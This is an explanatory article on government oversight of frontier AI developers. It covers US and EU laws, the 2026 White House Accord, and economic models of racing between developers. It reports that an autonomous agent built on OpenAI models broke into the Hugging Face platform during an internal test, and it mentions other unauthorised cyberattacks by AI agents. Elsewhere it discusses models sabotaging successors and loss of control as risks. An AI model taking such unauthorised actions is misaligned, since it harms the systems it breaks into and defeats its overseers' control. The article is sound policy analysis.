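# Government oversight of frontier AI developers and its cost to innovation

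## Frontier developers and how governments came to oversee them

Government oversight of frontier AI developers covers the laws, executive orders and agreements under which public authorities supervise the few companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence models. The European Union and several US states have passed such laws since 2024. The US federal government has relied mostly on voluntary arrangements, and none of the bills in Congress that would impose binding duties has become law, as Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie has noted. Supporters of binding rules argue that a failure at one of these companies could injure very large numbers of people who had no say in building the model. Opponents argue that the rules would slow a useful technology or let China take the lead in it. The dispute depends on how much safety a given rule adds and how much it slows innovation,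 both of which are hard to measure.

### What a frontier model is, and who builds one

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract or help plan an experiment. A frontier developer is a company that trains a frontier model, as distinct from the businesses and people who use it. In *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) counted seven frontier models in May 2026, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Developers keep training stronger models, so any such list goes out of date within months.

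A developer trains a model by running an enormous number of calculations over text, images and other data, adjusting the model's weights with each round. The weights are numbers that scale the signals passing between the network's artificial neurons, and so determine how the model turns an input into an output. For practical purposes the weights are the model, since anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run and alter it.

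Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Most frontier laws set a compute threshold and cover models trained with more operations than that. The threshold is 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California and New York. A chip that sustained a thousand trillion operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach 10^26, and ten thousand such chips would need about four months. According to figures Sexton takes from the research group Epoch AI, at least 30 models had passed the EU threshold by June 2025, and only a handful had passed the American one.

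Legislators use compute as a proxy for capability because a developer can calculate it in advance, whereas a model's capabilities are unknown until someone tests it. EU authorities may also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities warrant it.

A legislature can regulate the developer separately from the users because the developer controls different things. The developer chooses the training data and the safeguards, holds the weights, and can test the model before any outsider sees it. Unless it has published the weights, it can usually also change or withdraw the model for everyone at once. A hospital that rents access to the model can do none of this, but it controls how the model is used, including which decisions to hand over and whether a doctor checks the answer. Some laws address only use. The Take It Down Act, a US federal statute, punishes people who distribute intimate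 images without consent and places no technical restriction on the tool.

The line between developing and using AI is blurred because developers use their own models long before they sell them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. The breach began in an internal OpenAI test that used an unreleased model. Two days later, two members of the House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown of the most powerful systems. But according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that an operator offers to others, and incidents outside structured testing, so it probably would not have applied to the OpenAI breach.

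### Rules that apply before harm and after it

Governments can use four tools before harm occurs. Under a disclosure rule, the developer must publish a safety framework, its written plan for finding, measuring and reducing severe risks. In an audit, an outsider checks whether the developer does what the plan promises; several US proposals would give this job to independent verification organizations, private bodies that the government licenses. In a pre-release evaluation, someone tests the model for dangerous capabilities before the developer releases it. Approval, or licensing, forbids release until a public authority agrees to it, whereas the other three tools allow release unless someone acts to stop it.

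Two more tools apply when something has begun to go wrong. An incident report notifies the government that a model has caused, or nearly caused, a serious safety failure. An emergency order suspends or restricts a model because of imminent danger. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce issue such an order after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The wording varies between US frontier laws, but catastrophic risk roughly means a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from listed causes such as biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model.

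Liability and penalties come after the harm. Liability lets the injured party sue for damages, and two pending bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would create that right for victims of hacking by AI agents. Penalties are fines or prosecutions by the state. The AI Kill Switch Act would set fines of up to $2 million a day, and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

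Rules that apply after harm occurs also affect conduct beforehand, since a company that expects a lawsuit takes care to avoid one. The company can choose its own precautions, so these rules impose little burden if nothing goes wrong. But they depend on tracing the damage to a company that can pay for it.

### What "innovation" can mean

The executive order that President Donald Trump signed in June 2026 opens with a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The word "innovation" is undefined there, as it is in most of this debate. It could mean that the best models improve faster, that more firms compete to build them, that more businesses and people adopt them, that products get cheaper, or that researchers can study and modify models openly. These often change independently, so a rule can slow improvement in the best models without affecting adoption.

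If the government takes a month to test each new frontier model, new capabilities reach customers up to a month late, but a start-up that builds bookkeeping software on last year's model is unaffected. A paperwork duty that occupies ten lawyers would barely affect a company with billions in revenue, and the best models would improve as fast as before, but it might keep a newcomer out of the market. A ban on publishing model weights would hurt university researchers and firms that build cheap products on free models, while companies that sell access to closed models might even gain.

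On 12 June 2026, the US government barred non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The directive directly reduced adoption but did not forbid Anthropic to train its next model. Some regulatory duties could increase adoption if banks or hospitals are more willing to buy models that an outsider has audited. Saying that a law "harms innovation" is therefore incomplete without specifying which kind of innovation is lost and which firms lose it.

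### From licensing proposals to the White House Accord

In 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI was among those advocating licences for powerful frontier models, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. President Joe Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading companies that July and September. On 30 October he signed Executive Order 14110, which, among other things, required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

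Negotiators reworked the draft EU AI Act in 2023 to cover generative models, and the Act became law in 2024. It places documentation duties on developers of general-purpose models and heavier duties on those whose models pose a "systemic risk".

California nearly went further with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have put obligations on developers, the companies that supply their computing power, and auditors. It would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, a "kill switch" that, according to CSIS, went well beyond anything the EU's negotiators had considered. Much of the industry fought the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that singling out models by their size and cost could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.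 He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to even basic functions.

Those are largely arguments for regulating uses, but the laws that followed regulate developers. Newsom commissioned an expert report, which recommended transparency when it appeared in June 2025. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York followed in December with a similar law, the RAISE Act. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, the sort of size test the veto message had criticised. But its duties are much lighter than those in the vetoed bill, and that seems to have mattered more than where the threshold was set. Illinois has since added compulsory outside audits in its own law, SB 315.

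The Trump administration opposed state laws of this kind and began its term intent on deregulation. Anthropic's Mythos model complicated that stance in April 2026, when the company restricted its release because it could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of an order that would allow such models to be released to the public only after "they've been proven safe".

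Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, was less demanding. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency then determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with the government. Under Section 3(c), these provisions cannot be read to authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the scheme covers little if major developers decline to take part.

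So far the doubt has been about whether developers are free to decline the government's requests. On 26 June OpenAI said that it was restricting a new model at the Trump administration's request, and hours later Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). In July two unnamed people told CNBC that officials were now dictating who got early access, according to a CNBC report that ChinaTechNews republished as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves releases.

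The administration finished the testing framework in August but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. That may be more than outsiders can establish without reading the framework. Still, the directive of 12 June had already shown that the government has compulsory powers to fall back on, and a company deciding whether to volunteer will take them into account.

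The Hugging Face breach, one of several unauthorised cyberattacks by AI agents that came to light that summer, brought louder calls for a law. Trump's answer was a one-page agreement. On 29 September 2026 he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the four layers of control that each company promised:

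- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that keep them from hacking or otherwise gaining unintended access to systems
- an internal team to make sure that those controls work, and to fix them when they do not
- an independent external auditor to assess the same controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors to oversee the work and receive the reports

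The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord is voluntary and says only that turning its steps into law may make sense over time. Trump called the approach "self-policing". At first the Accord had no timetable. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies told officials they would form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

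Those officials belong to the Super Intelligence Force, a group under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Trump announced the group on 4 October, and it has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The administration now officially calls AI "super intelligence". The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, has therefore become CAISSI, with a second S for superintelligence, according to Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*.

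On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the margins at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats still lack the 60 votes usually needed to end debate in the Senate and the two-thirds majority in each chamber needed to override a veto. Any frontier AI law in the next two years will therefore need Republican votes and, most likely, Trump's signature.

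*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals under consideration by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. The revised FRONTIER Act, the least prescriptive, would set no binding federal safety standards. Lawmakers have reached no clear consensus on which ideas to keep, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

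### Three positions

Advocates of binding public control want government to set safety standards for frontier models and have the power to delay or stop any model that fails them. Those who would regulate uses and harms want the law to apply to people and companies that misuse AI or cause damage with it, not to development. Supporters of disclosure checked by outsiders would let developers write their own safety plans but require them to publish the plans, report incidents, and have independent auditors test whether they follow the plans.

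Much of the disagreement is about facts. People disagree about whether companies competing this hard would hold back without a law that binds them all, how much a month's delay improves safety, and how much existing rules have hindered innovation, and in which of the senses above. They also differ over which developers a law should cover, whether its burdens would protect the largest of them, and what to do about models whose weights anyone can download. Another dispute is whether differing state laws, or Chinese competitors, make strict rules self-defeating. All three positions rely to some degree on public officials, who may or may not be able to judge these systems competently and fairly.

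## The case for binding public control

Advocates of binding public control argue that frontier developers would take too little care even if their managers were honest and competent. A developer bears only part of the harm from a catastrophe, knows more about its models than the public does, and falls behind its rivals if it slows down alone. Publishing a safety plan would narrow the gap in knowledge, but it would not make the company pay for the harm or slow its rivals.

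### Why developers may take too little care

The argument took its present form in 2023, when the first proposals to license frontier models appeared. Its proponents gave three reasons for treating these models differently from other software. Dangerous capabilities can emerge without the developer expecting them. Once a model is in use, nobody can reliably prevent its misuse. And models can spread quickly, through theft or publication, to people who remove the safeguards. They concluded that self-regulation was unlikely to protect the public. They wanted government, industry and outside experts to write safety standards together and revise them often. They also wanted developers to have a duty to keep regulators informed, and they wanted enforcement, with licensing as the strictest form.

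People can support binding public control of AI without favoring regulation in general. In a personal 2023 post on the website of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, one writer argued that the US "generally over-regulates" and that most people underrate the benefits of rapid innovation. The writer still wanted ambitious regulation of advanced AI, because half of the experts who answered a survey saw a reasonable chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction.

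The economic argument is about an externality, a cost that falls on people other than those who decide on the activity. Suppose a company worth $500 billion trains a model that causes $5 trillion of damage. The shareholders can lose no more than their $500 billion, so nine-tenths of the loss falls on other people. When considering another month of testing, a purely commercial company would weigh the full cost of that month against only a tenth of the harm it might prevent. Larger court awards make no difference once the company is bankrupt, so advocates want rules that apply before the harm occurs.

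A frontier AI developer sees its test results months before anyone else does, and it has commercial reasons to withhold them. Legislators cannot limit a capability they don't know about, and customers cannot avoid it.

### Gan's model of the race

A company that accepted both points might still refuse to slow down, because its rivals would overtake it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies that pressure by modeling three companies going through a "takeoff period". It starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

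Each company divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research (which trains stronger models) and safety research. At full speed, half goes to capability research and 5% to safety, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Halving the capability share to 25% extends that period only to about 22 months, partly because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a slower company has more of it at each later stage. Research also has diminishing returns, and four times the computing power only doubles the pace.

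The hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophe, such as a loss of control over a model. At 1% a month, the chance of catastrophe within a year is about 11%. Part of the hazard comes from using a powerful model, which adds risk every month, and the rest comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, which adds risk with every gain in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both. In Gan's baseline, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been.

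Delay gives safety research more time but also exposes the world to each AI model for longer. In the baseline, the gain in knowledge outweighs the added exposure, and the case for slowing down depends on that. If safety research produced no knowledge, neither the companies nor a regulator in Gan's model would have a reason to slow down.

The companies are also competing for a commercial prize, and a lead improves their chances of winning it. A company one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with about 33% if all three were level. A catastrophe at any one of them would destroy the prize for all three.

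Gan then works out how much safety a month must buy before a company will accept the delay. Under a common rule all three companies arrive a month later, so nobody's chance at the prize changes. The only cost is waiting longer for the profits, and a month is worth accepting if it reduces the cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points. A company that decides for itself needs a much larger reduction:

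Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ measures how strongly a head start improves the odds (0.075 a month), and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value (one half). For three companies, the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%. They add up to about 8.3% a month, 33 times what the common rule requires. The first term is three times the discount rate because a company that delays makes all three safer but counts only its own third of the benefit. The second term reflects each company's incentive to win the prize.

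| Gan's baseline, three companies | Share of compute on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All race | 50% | 75% |
| All race, with 25% of compute on safety | 75% | 53.6% |
| One slows down alone | 0.06%, rivals 35% | 57% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 5.8% |
| Common rule, with 25% of compute on safety | not stated | 4.1% |

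Under the common rule, the takeoff period lasts 69 months instead of 18. Using only 0.06% of compute for research is close to a halt, at least at first. But if compute doubles every six months, it grows almost 3,000-fold in 69 months, so by the end 0.06% of it is more than all the compute the companies had at the start.

The common rule in this model maximises the companies' joint profits and gives no weight to the people a catastrophe would kill or ruin. So, on these numbers, even a cartel that cared nothing for the public would go far more slowly than three competitors do. The rule also leaves out what customers lose by waiting for better models, so 69 months is not an estimate of the best pace for society.

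Spending more on safety without limiting speed achieves much less. In Gan's model, requiring every company to put 25% of its compute into safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to 53.6%. One reason is diminishing returns, since five times the safety compute speeds up learning only about 1.6 times. The other is that the companies respond to the lower danger by putting all of the remaining 75% into capability research. Gan probably exaggerates this response, because the companies in the model earn nothing from customers during the race and can abandon them at no cost, which no real company could do. The comparison is still relevant to the White House Accord, whose signatories promised audits and controls but no limit on speed. Under the model's assumptions, the Accord could lower the risk through extra safety effort but would not end the race.

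Restraint by one company also achieves little. If one of the three slows to the 0.06% that the common rule would set, the other two reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, and either can still cause a catastrophe that ruins everyone. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57%, a drop about 27% as large as when the same limit binds all three. The central argument for a law is that a company that slows down alone gives up its chance at the prize for only a modest gain in safety.

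Gan's inputs are judgements about a scenario, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. Gan also sets the strength of the contest so that racing companies choose to spend half their compute on research. Gan therefore assumes an 18-month race, rather than predicting one, and works out what incentives could produce it.

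If the danger at full speed is 25% instead of the baseline 75%, a common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the baseline. For a racing company to find a month's delay worthwhile, the delay must cut the hazard by 1.7%, about seven times the reduction required under the common rule, compared with 33 times in the baseline. The share of this gap explained by the prize depends on whether Gan removes the prize or the externality first. Averaged over the two orders, that share is 44%, compared with 65% in the baseline.

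Even 25% is well above the median estimates of 5% to 10% in surveys of AI researchers, although the surveys did not ask them to assume a full-speed takeoff. Gan's result that competing companies go too fast holds in both cases, but the size of a law's benefit depends on a probability that nobody has measured.

### When rivals restrain each other

Each firm in Gan's model picks one research share and keeps it, so it cannot respond to its rivals. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. They ask when firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without government intervention.

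In this model, safety advances at a steady rate whatever the two firms do. A disaster is possible only when the more capable firm is beyond the level that safety has reached. It can then strike at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk stays the same or rises as the gap widens. A firm earns more as its own capability rises and less as its rival's does. Pacing means advancing only as fast as safety does.

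The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is compared with the profit a firm gives up by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh measure the danger by an "effective hazard", the constant disaster rate that would make racing as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it.

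- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), pacing cannot last. This is the profit growth that the firms give up by slowing together, and it is worth more to them than the safety.
- If it lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, the firms may either race or pace, and each outcome sustains itself once both expect it.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing breaks down. Even against a rival that never slows, the leader does better to hold back for a while.

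In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, which puts the two boundaries at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which falls between them. Both firms would earn more by pacing together. But the leader races, because slowing while its rival keeps racing would leave it about 1.5% worse off than racing from the start.

A large enough shared danger can stop a race without a law, and so can a credible threat to resume racing if the other firm cheats. This weakens the claim that only a law can stop a race. Faster safety progress and more patient investors also help. But if safety is already far behind at the start, the leader keeps racing even under the strategy that would otherwise lead to pacing.

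Where both outcomes are possible, a government rule could still help by moving the firms to the one they both prefer. The low-danger case is more troubling because the danger is "low" only relative to profits. The firms count a disaster only as the end of their own earnings, so a risk their shareholders would accept might be intolerable to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took the rest of society's losses into account. Nobody has measured the quantities that would show which case applies to real developers.

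Restraint is harder when firms can hide their capabilities. If a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, some months after building it, the firm can race in secret and gain an irreversible lead before its rival responds. In the middle range of danger, pacing survives only if the delay before deployment is short enough and the hazard has a low enough ceiling. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the time before a rival learns of the cheating. This supports compulsory inspection, which might be enough in the middle range without a speed limit. If the danger is too low to restrain the firms, openness will not make them pace themselves.

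### What advocates ask for

The oldest request is for a licence, or approval before release. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for frontier models to be tested and audited like aircraft, with their release blocked or reversed if they fall short. His own company would be subject to the rule. Requiring approval puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has the information, whereas a regulator acting after release has to discover the danger for itself.

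But approval before release does not stop a company from training a dangerous model or using it internally, as OpenAI did in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. It also does not slow the race, since companies can keep building stronger models while they wait for permission to release the last one.

Some advocates therefore want limits on development. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing the frontier". In September Amodei argued for slowing capability development so that safety research and public institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support.

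The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, describes how such limits might work. The group calls its proposals tentative and says that it worked them out in about a week. It offers four options, which a government could mostly adopt in order of difficulty:

- a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on outside customers
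- minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, with the results and most of the code published
- a limit on the models that companies may use to automate AI research, perhaps only those that finished training at least nine months earlier
- a cap on risk, which several outside assessors would estimate for each company

The group requires publication because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. A company that used its safety compute for capability research would pay the full cost and have to share the results with competitors, so it would have little reason to try.

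Companies can undermine Gan's 25% safety rule by taking compute from customers and putting it into the race. A minimum for customers would prevent this. Together the two minimums leave 5% of compute for capability research. If every company is limited to 5% and safety spending doesn't change, Gan's probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 40%. More safety research should lower it further. But the AI Futures Project assumes that published safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would. That would be equivalent to a common limit of 10%, at which Gan's probability is 52%.

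The group prefers the cap on risk, which it bases on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. Assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk of a company's plans for a coming period, and the government would average their estimates and forbid the company to exceed a limit. The group's example is a 1% risk per month of AI permanently taking power from humans. Three companies that each ran that risk would reach a combined 40% in about 17 months. The group admits that this threshold is enormously high. By comparison, the US Federal Aviation Administration allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic aircraft failure per flight hour. The group chose 40% because it thought this was roughly the level of risk the US could achieve alone while staying ahead of China, compared with 75% at full speed.

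Unlike a limit on the speed of development, a cap on risk would give a company a reason to withdraw a model at once if it caught the model trying to sabotage its successor. The company would also have a reason to use a less efficient design that people can monitor more easily, and it could move faster when its evidence of safety was strong. A fixed limit on research compute would add most of its extra time early in the takeoff, but the group thinks that time is more valuable later, when models are more dangerous and also more useful for safety research.

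A limit that binds only American companies probably could not last for Gan's 69 months. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up in about a year if US developers stopped. Gan's more realistic result for such a limit is therefore the one that allows a delay of at most 12 months, in which the probability of catastrophe is 47%, compared with 5.8% for the 69-month delay.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes further than any of these. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it later that month. The bill would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence, and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie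 Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The department would monitor frontier models at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence.

People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution. The bill would also commit the US to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use measures such as export controls.

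The sponsors present the pause as something the companies have already promised. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quotes statements in which Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. If the racing argument is correct, a company can keep such a promise without falling behind only if its rivals have to do the same. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety staff.

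The bill's definition of superintelligence is a weak point. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from the day of the announcement, included any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That might describe models already on sale. The bill as introduced covers systems that exceed humans in most domains or could threaten or displace the federal government, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. But Crowell & Moring list further criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without permission, which OpenAI's agents did in July. The permanent ban may cover models that companies already run if any one criterion is enough, but if a system has to meet all of them, the ban might apply only once the system is too dangerous to shut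 down safely.

Other politicians would forbid recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed has proposed banning it outright, along with superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of it until federal safeguards are in place, with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems.

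### Setting a limit without knowing the right speed

Advocates can defend a limit even if, as critics object, no regulator knows how fast AI ought to develop, because the companies do not know either. If the racing argument holds, the present pace results from each company's fear of the others, and nobody chose it as the best balance of benefit and danger. A regulator's guess would then only have to strike a better balance than the present pace does.

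Gan's results suggest that even a rough guess at the right limit on research could help. In the baseline, the best common rule cuts research to 0.06% of compute, but a limit of 10%, more than a hundred times looser, still lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 52%. The regulator could also correct its mistakes. The AI Futures Project proposes that the government measure the capabilities of companies' internal models, for instance with an index that combines many tests, and tighten or relax the limits in response. The project would start with pilots, such as requiring companies to spend 5% to 20% of compute on safety research.

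A cap on risk would let each company go as fast as it can show to be safe, so regulators would not have to set a speed. But assessors would have to estimate the risk, and their estimates would be hard to check. Aviation regulators can compare theirs with the record of millions of flights, but no such record exists for an event that has never happened. The AI Futures Project also expects companies to press assessors for low numbers, and warns that a hostile government could abuse a cap based on judgement more easily than a compute limit that applies equally to everyone.

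Even a rough limit requires the regulator to know that delay makes the world safer. In a variant of Gan's model where the full-speed takeoff lasts nine months instead of 18, slowing down by a month helps most when companies spend 16% of their compute on research, and less at the speeds where they actually race. Starting too early could also waste the delay on models that are not yet very dangerous. The AI Futures Project is confident that strong limits would be worthwhile once AI can fully automate coding. Its members' median forecasts for that range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to impose strong limits now, but all support trying out moderate ones.

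## The case for regulating uses and harms instead of development

Many opponents of binding control accept that AI can do serious damage but prefer use-based regulation, which leaves model development mostly alone. Libertarian writers, technology investors and two computer scientists who support many other regulations all favour it, for different reasons.

### Who holds this view

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues for permissionless innovation, which lets people build and sell new things without prior approval and holds them responsible for any harm afterwards. The opposite default, the precautionary principle, keeps a new technology off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, Thierer (2023) compares the choice to presuming innovators innocent or guilty. He makes an exception for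 concrete, near-term threats, according to R Street's *The high price of regulating AI*.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is more concerned with competition. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) argues on the firm's behalf that large companies can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to complying with a complicated law, whereas start-ups cannot. The firm invests in AI companies and would gain from light rules, but it replies that its funds last 10 to 20 years, so it also needs a market that the public trusts.

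By July 2025, when it published its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration had turned federal policy away from the Biden administration's emphasis on safety and towards innovation and infrastructure. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes this shift. The administration has not kept consistently to use-based regulation, since its directive of 12 June 2026 restricted access to two models before anyone had shown that a foreign customer had misused them.

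In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists associated with Princeton, make a different case. They expect AI to change society slowly and under human control, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, because organisations take time to adopt new tools. They worry less about AI escaping human control than about people using it to exploit others or concentrate power. They support transparency requirements for developers, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and they call the choice between regulation and innovation a false one.

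### Benefits that nobody sees

People are more likely to blame a regulator for approving a dangerous product, whose victims can be counted, than for blocking a useful one, because nobody knows who would have gained from it. The Mercatus Center's *Soft Law*, a discussion of one of Thierer's books, calls the losses from blocked products "serious unseen consequences". Officials who want to avoid blame will therefore tend to block too much.

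Thierer takes his evidence from the history of American communications and computing. For most of the last century, broadcasters needed licences and the law shielded the telephone monopoly from competitors. New telephone products often offered only a longer cord or a different colour of handset. In the 1950s, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) allocated frequencies in ways that kept DuMont from establishing itself as a national television network, and viewers waited another 30 years for a new one, Fox. Computing, in contrast, was "born free". Steve Jobs and Bill Gates needed no licence to launch a computer or a program, and the courts and general consumer law dealt with any harm.

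This history shows how badly licensing can work when regulators also restrict who may enter a market. Most proposals for frontier AI would not do this, and a month of testing is a much smaller burden than a 30-year wait. Early personal computers could also do little damage to strangers, so it was safe to correct mistakes afterwards. Thierer's argument depends on the same being true of frontier models. Prevented disasters are also unseen, because nobody can name the people a safety rule saved. The argument is a good reason to count the losses from regulation, but it does not show that they are larger than the losses from having no regulation.

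### Uses that nobody can foresee

A frontier model has no fixed purpose, so neither its developer nor a regulator can list its uses in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this difficulty with the example of phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords. An attacker searches social media for a company's employees, has a model write each of them a persuasive email, and uses the passwords they give away. Each step looks innocent on its own. The model lacks the information to distinguish phishing from marketing, because only the attacker's software contains the whole plan. A model that refused the request would also refuse honest marketers.

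Perault uses the example of a hammer to support the investors' conclusion. The law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer, but legislators do not write special rules for making hammers. Nor did they regulate the technical protocols behind websites and email, although criminals use both.

Expert forecasts are a weak basis for early rules. Winter and Bullock note in *Radical Optionality* that forecasters underestimated solar power for more than a decade, repeatedly predicting that its growth would level off while the industry grew by roughly 25% a year. But if nobody can predict how people will use a model, a developer that releases one is also guessing that the uses will be harmless.

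The argument for regulating uses is strongest when the danger lies in the user's intentions, as in phishing, and weaker when there is no outside user, as in the Hugging Face breach. Supporters of use-based law could reply that OpenAI was the user, and that the law already forbids breaking into other people's computers. But then the law on uses would also apply to work inside the laboratory, and a developer might have to change how it trains and tests models to obey it.

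The Great American AI Act, a draft by two House members, would bar states from regulating frontier development for three years but let them regulate deployment. The American Action Forum finds that here, too, it is hard to say where development ends, because developers keep retraining and updating models after release and other companies build them into products.

### Rules that outlive their reasons

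Legislators who act early have to describe an industry as it looks at that moment. In a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a podcast from January 2026, the firm's policy staff argue that even the definition of AI is unstable, which makes rules on development easy to evade and quick to become obsolete. Narayanan and Kapoor give examples of categories that a law might fix too soon:

- A law might label all AI in insurance "high-risk", although one insurer uses it to decide claims and another only to read scanned forms.
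- A law might make the developer responsible for risks in every setting where someone deploys the model, although the developer cannot know what those settings are.
- A law might separate fully automated decisions from all others. A company that invents a good form of partial human supervision could then face the same burden as a company with no supervision at all.

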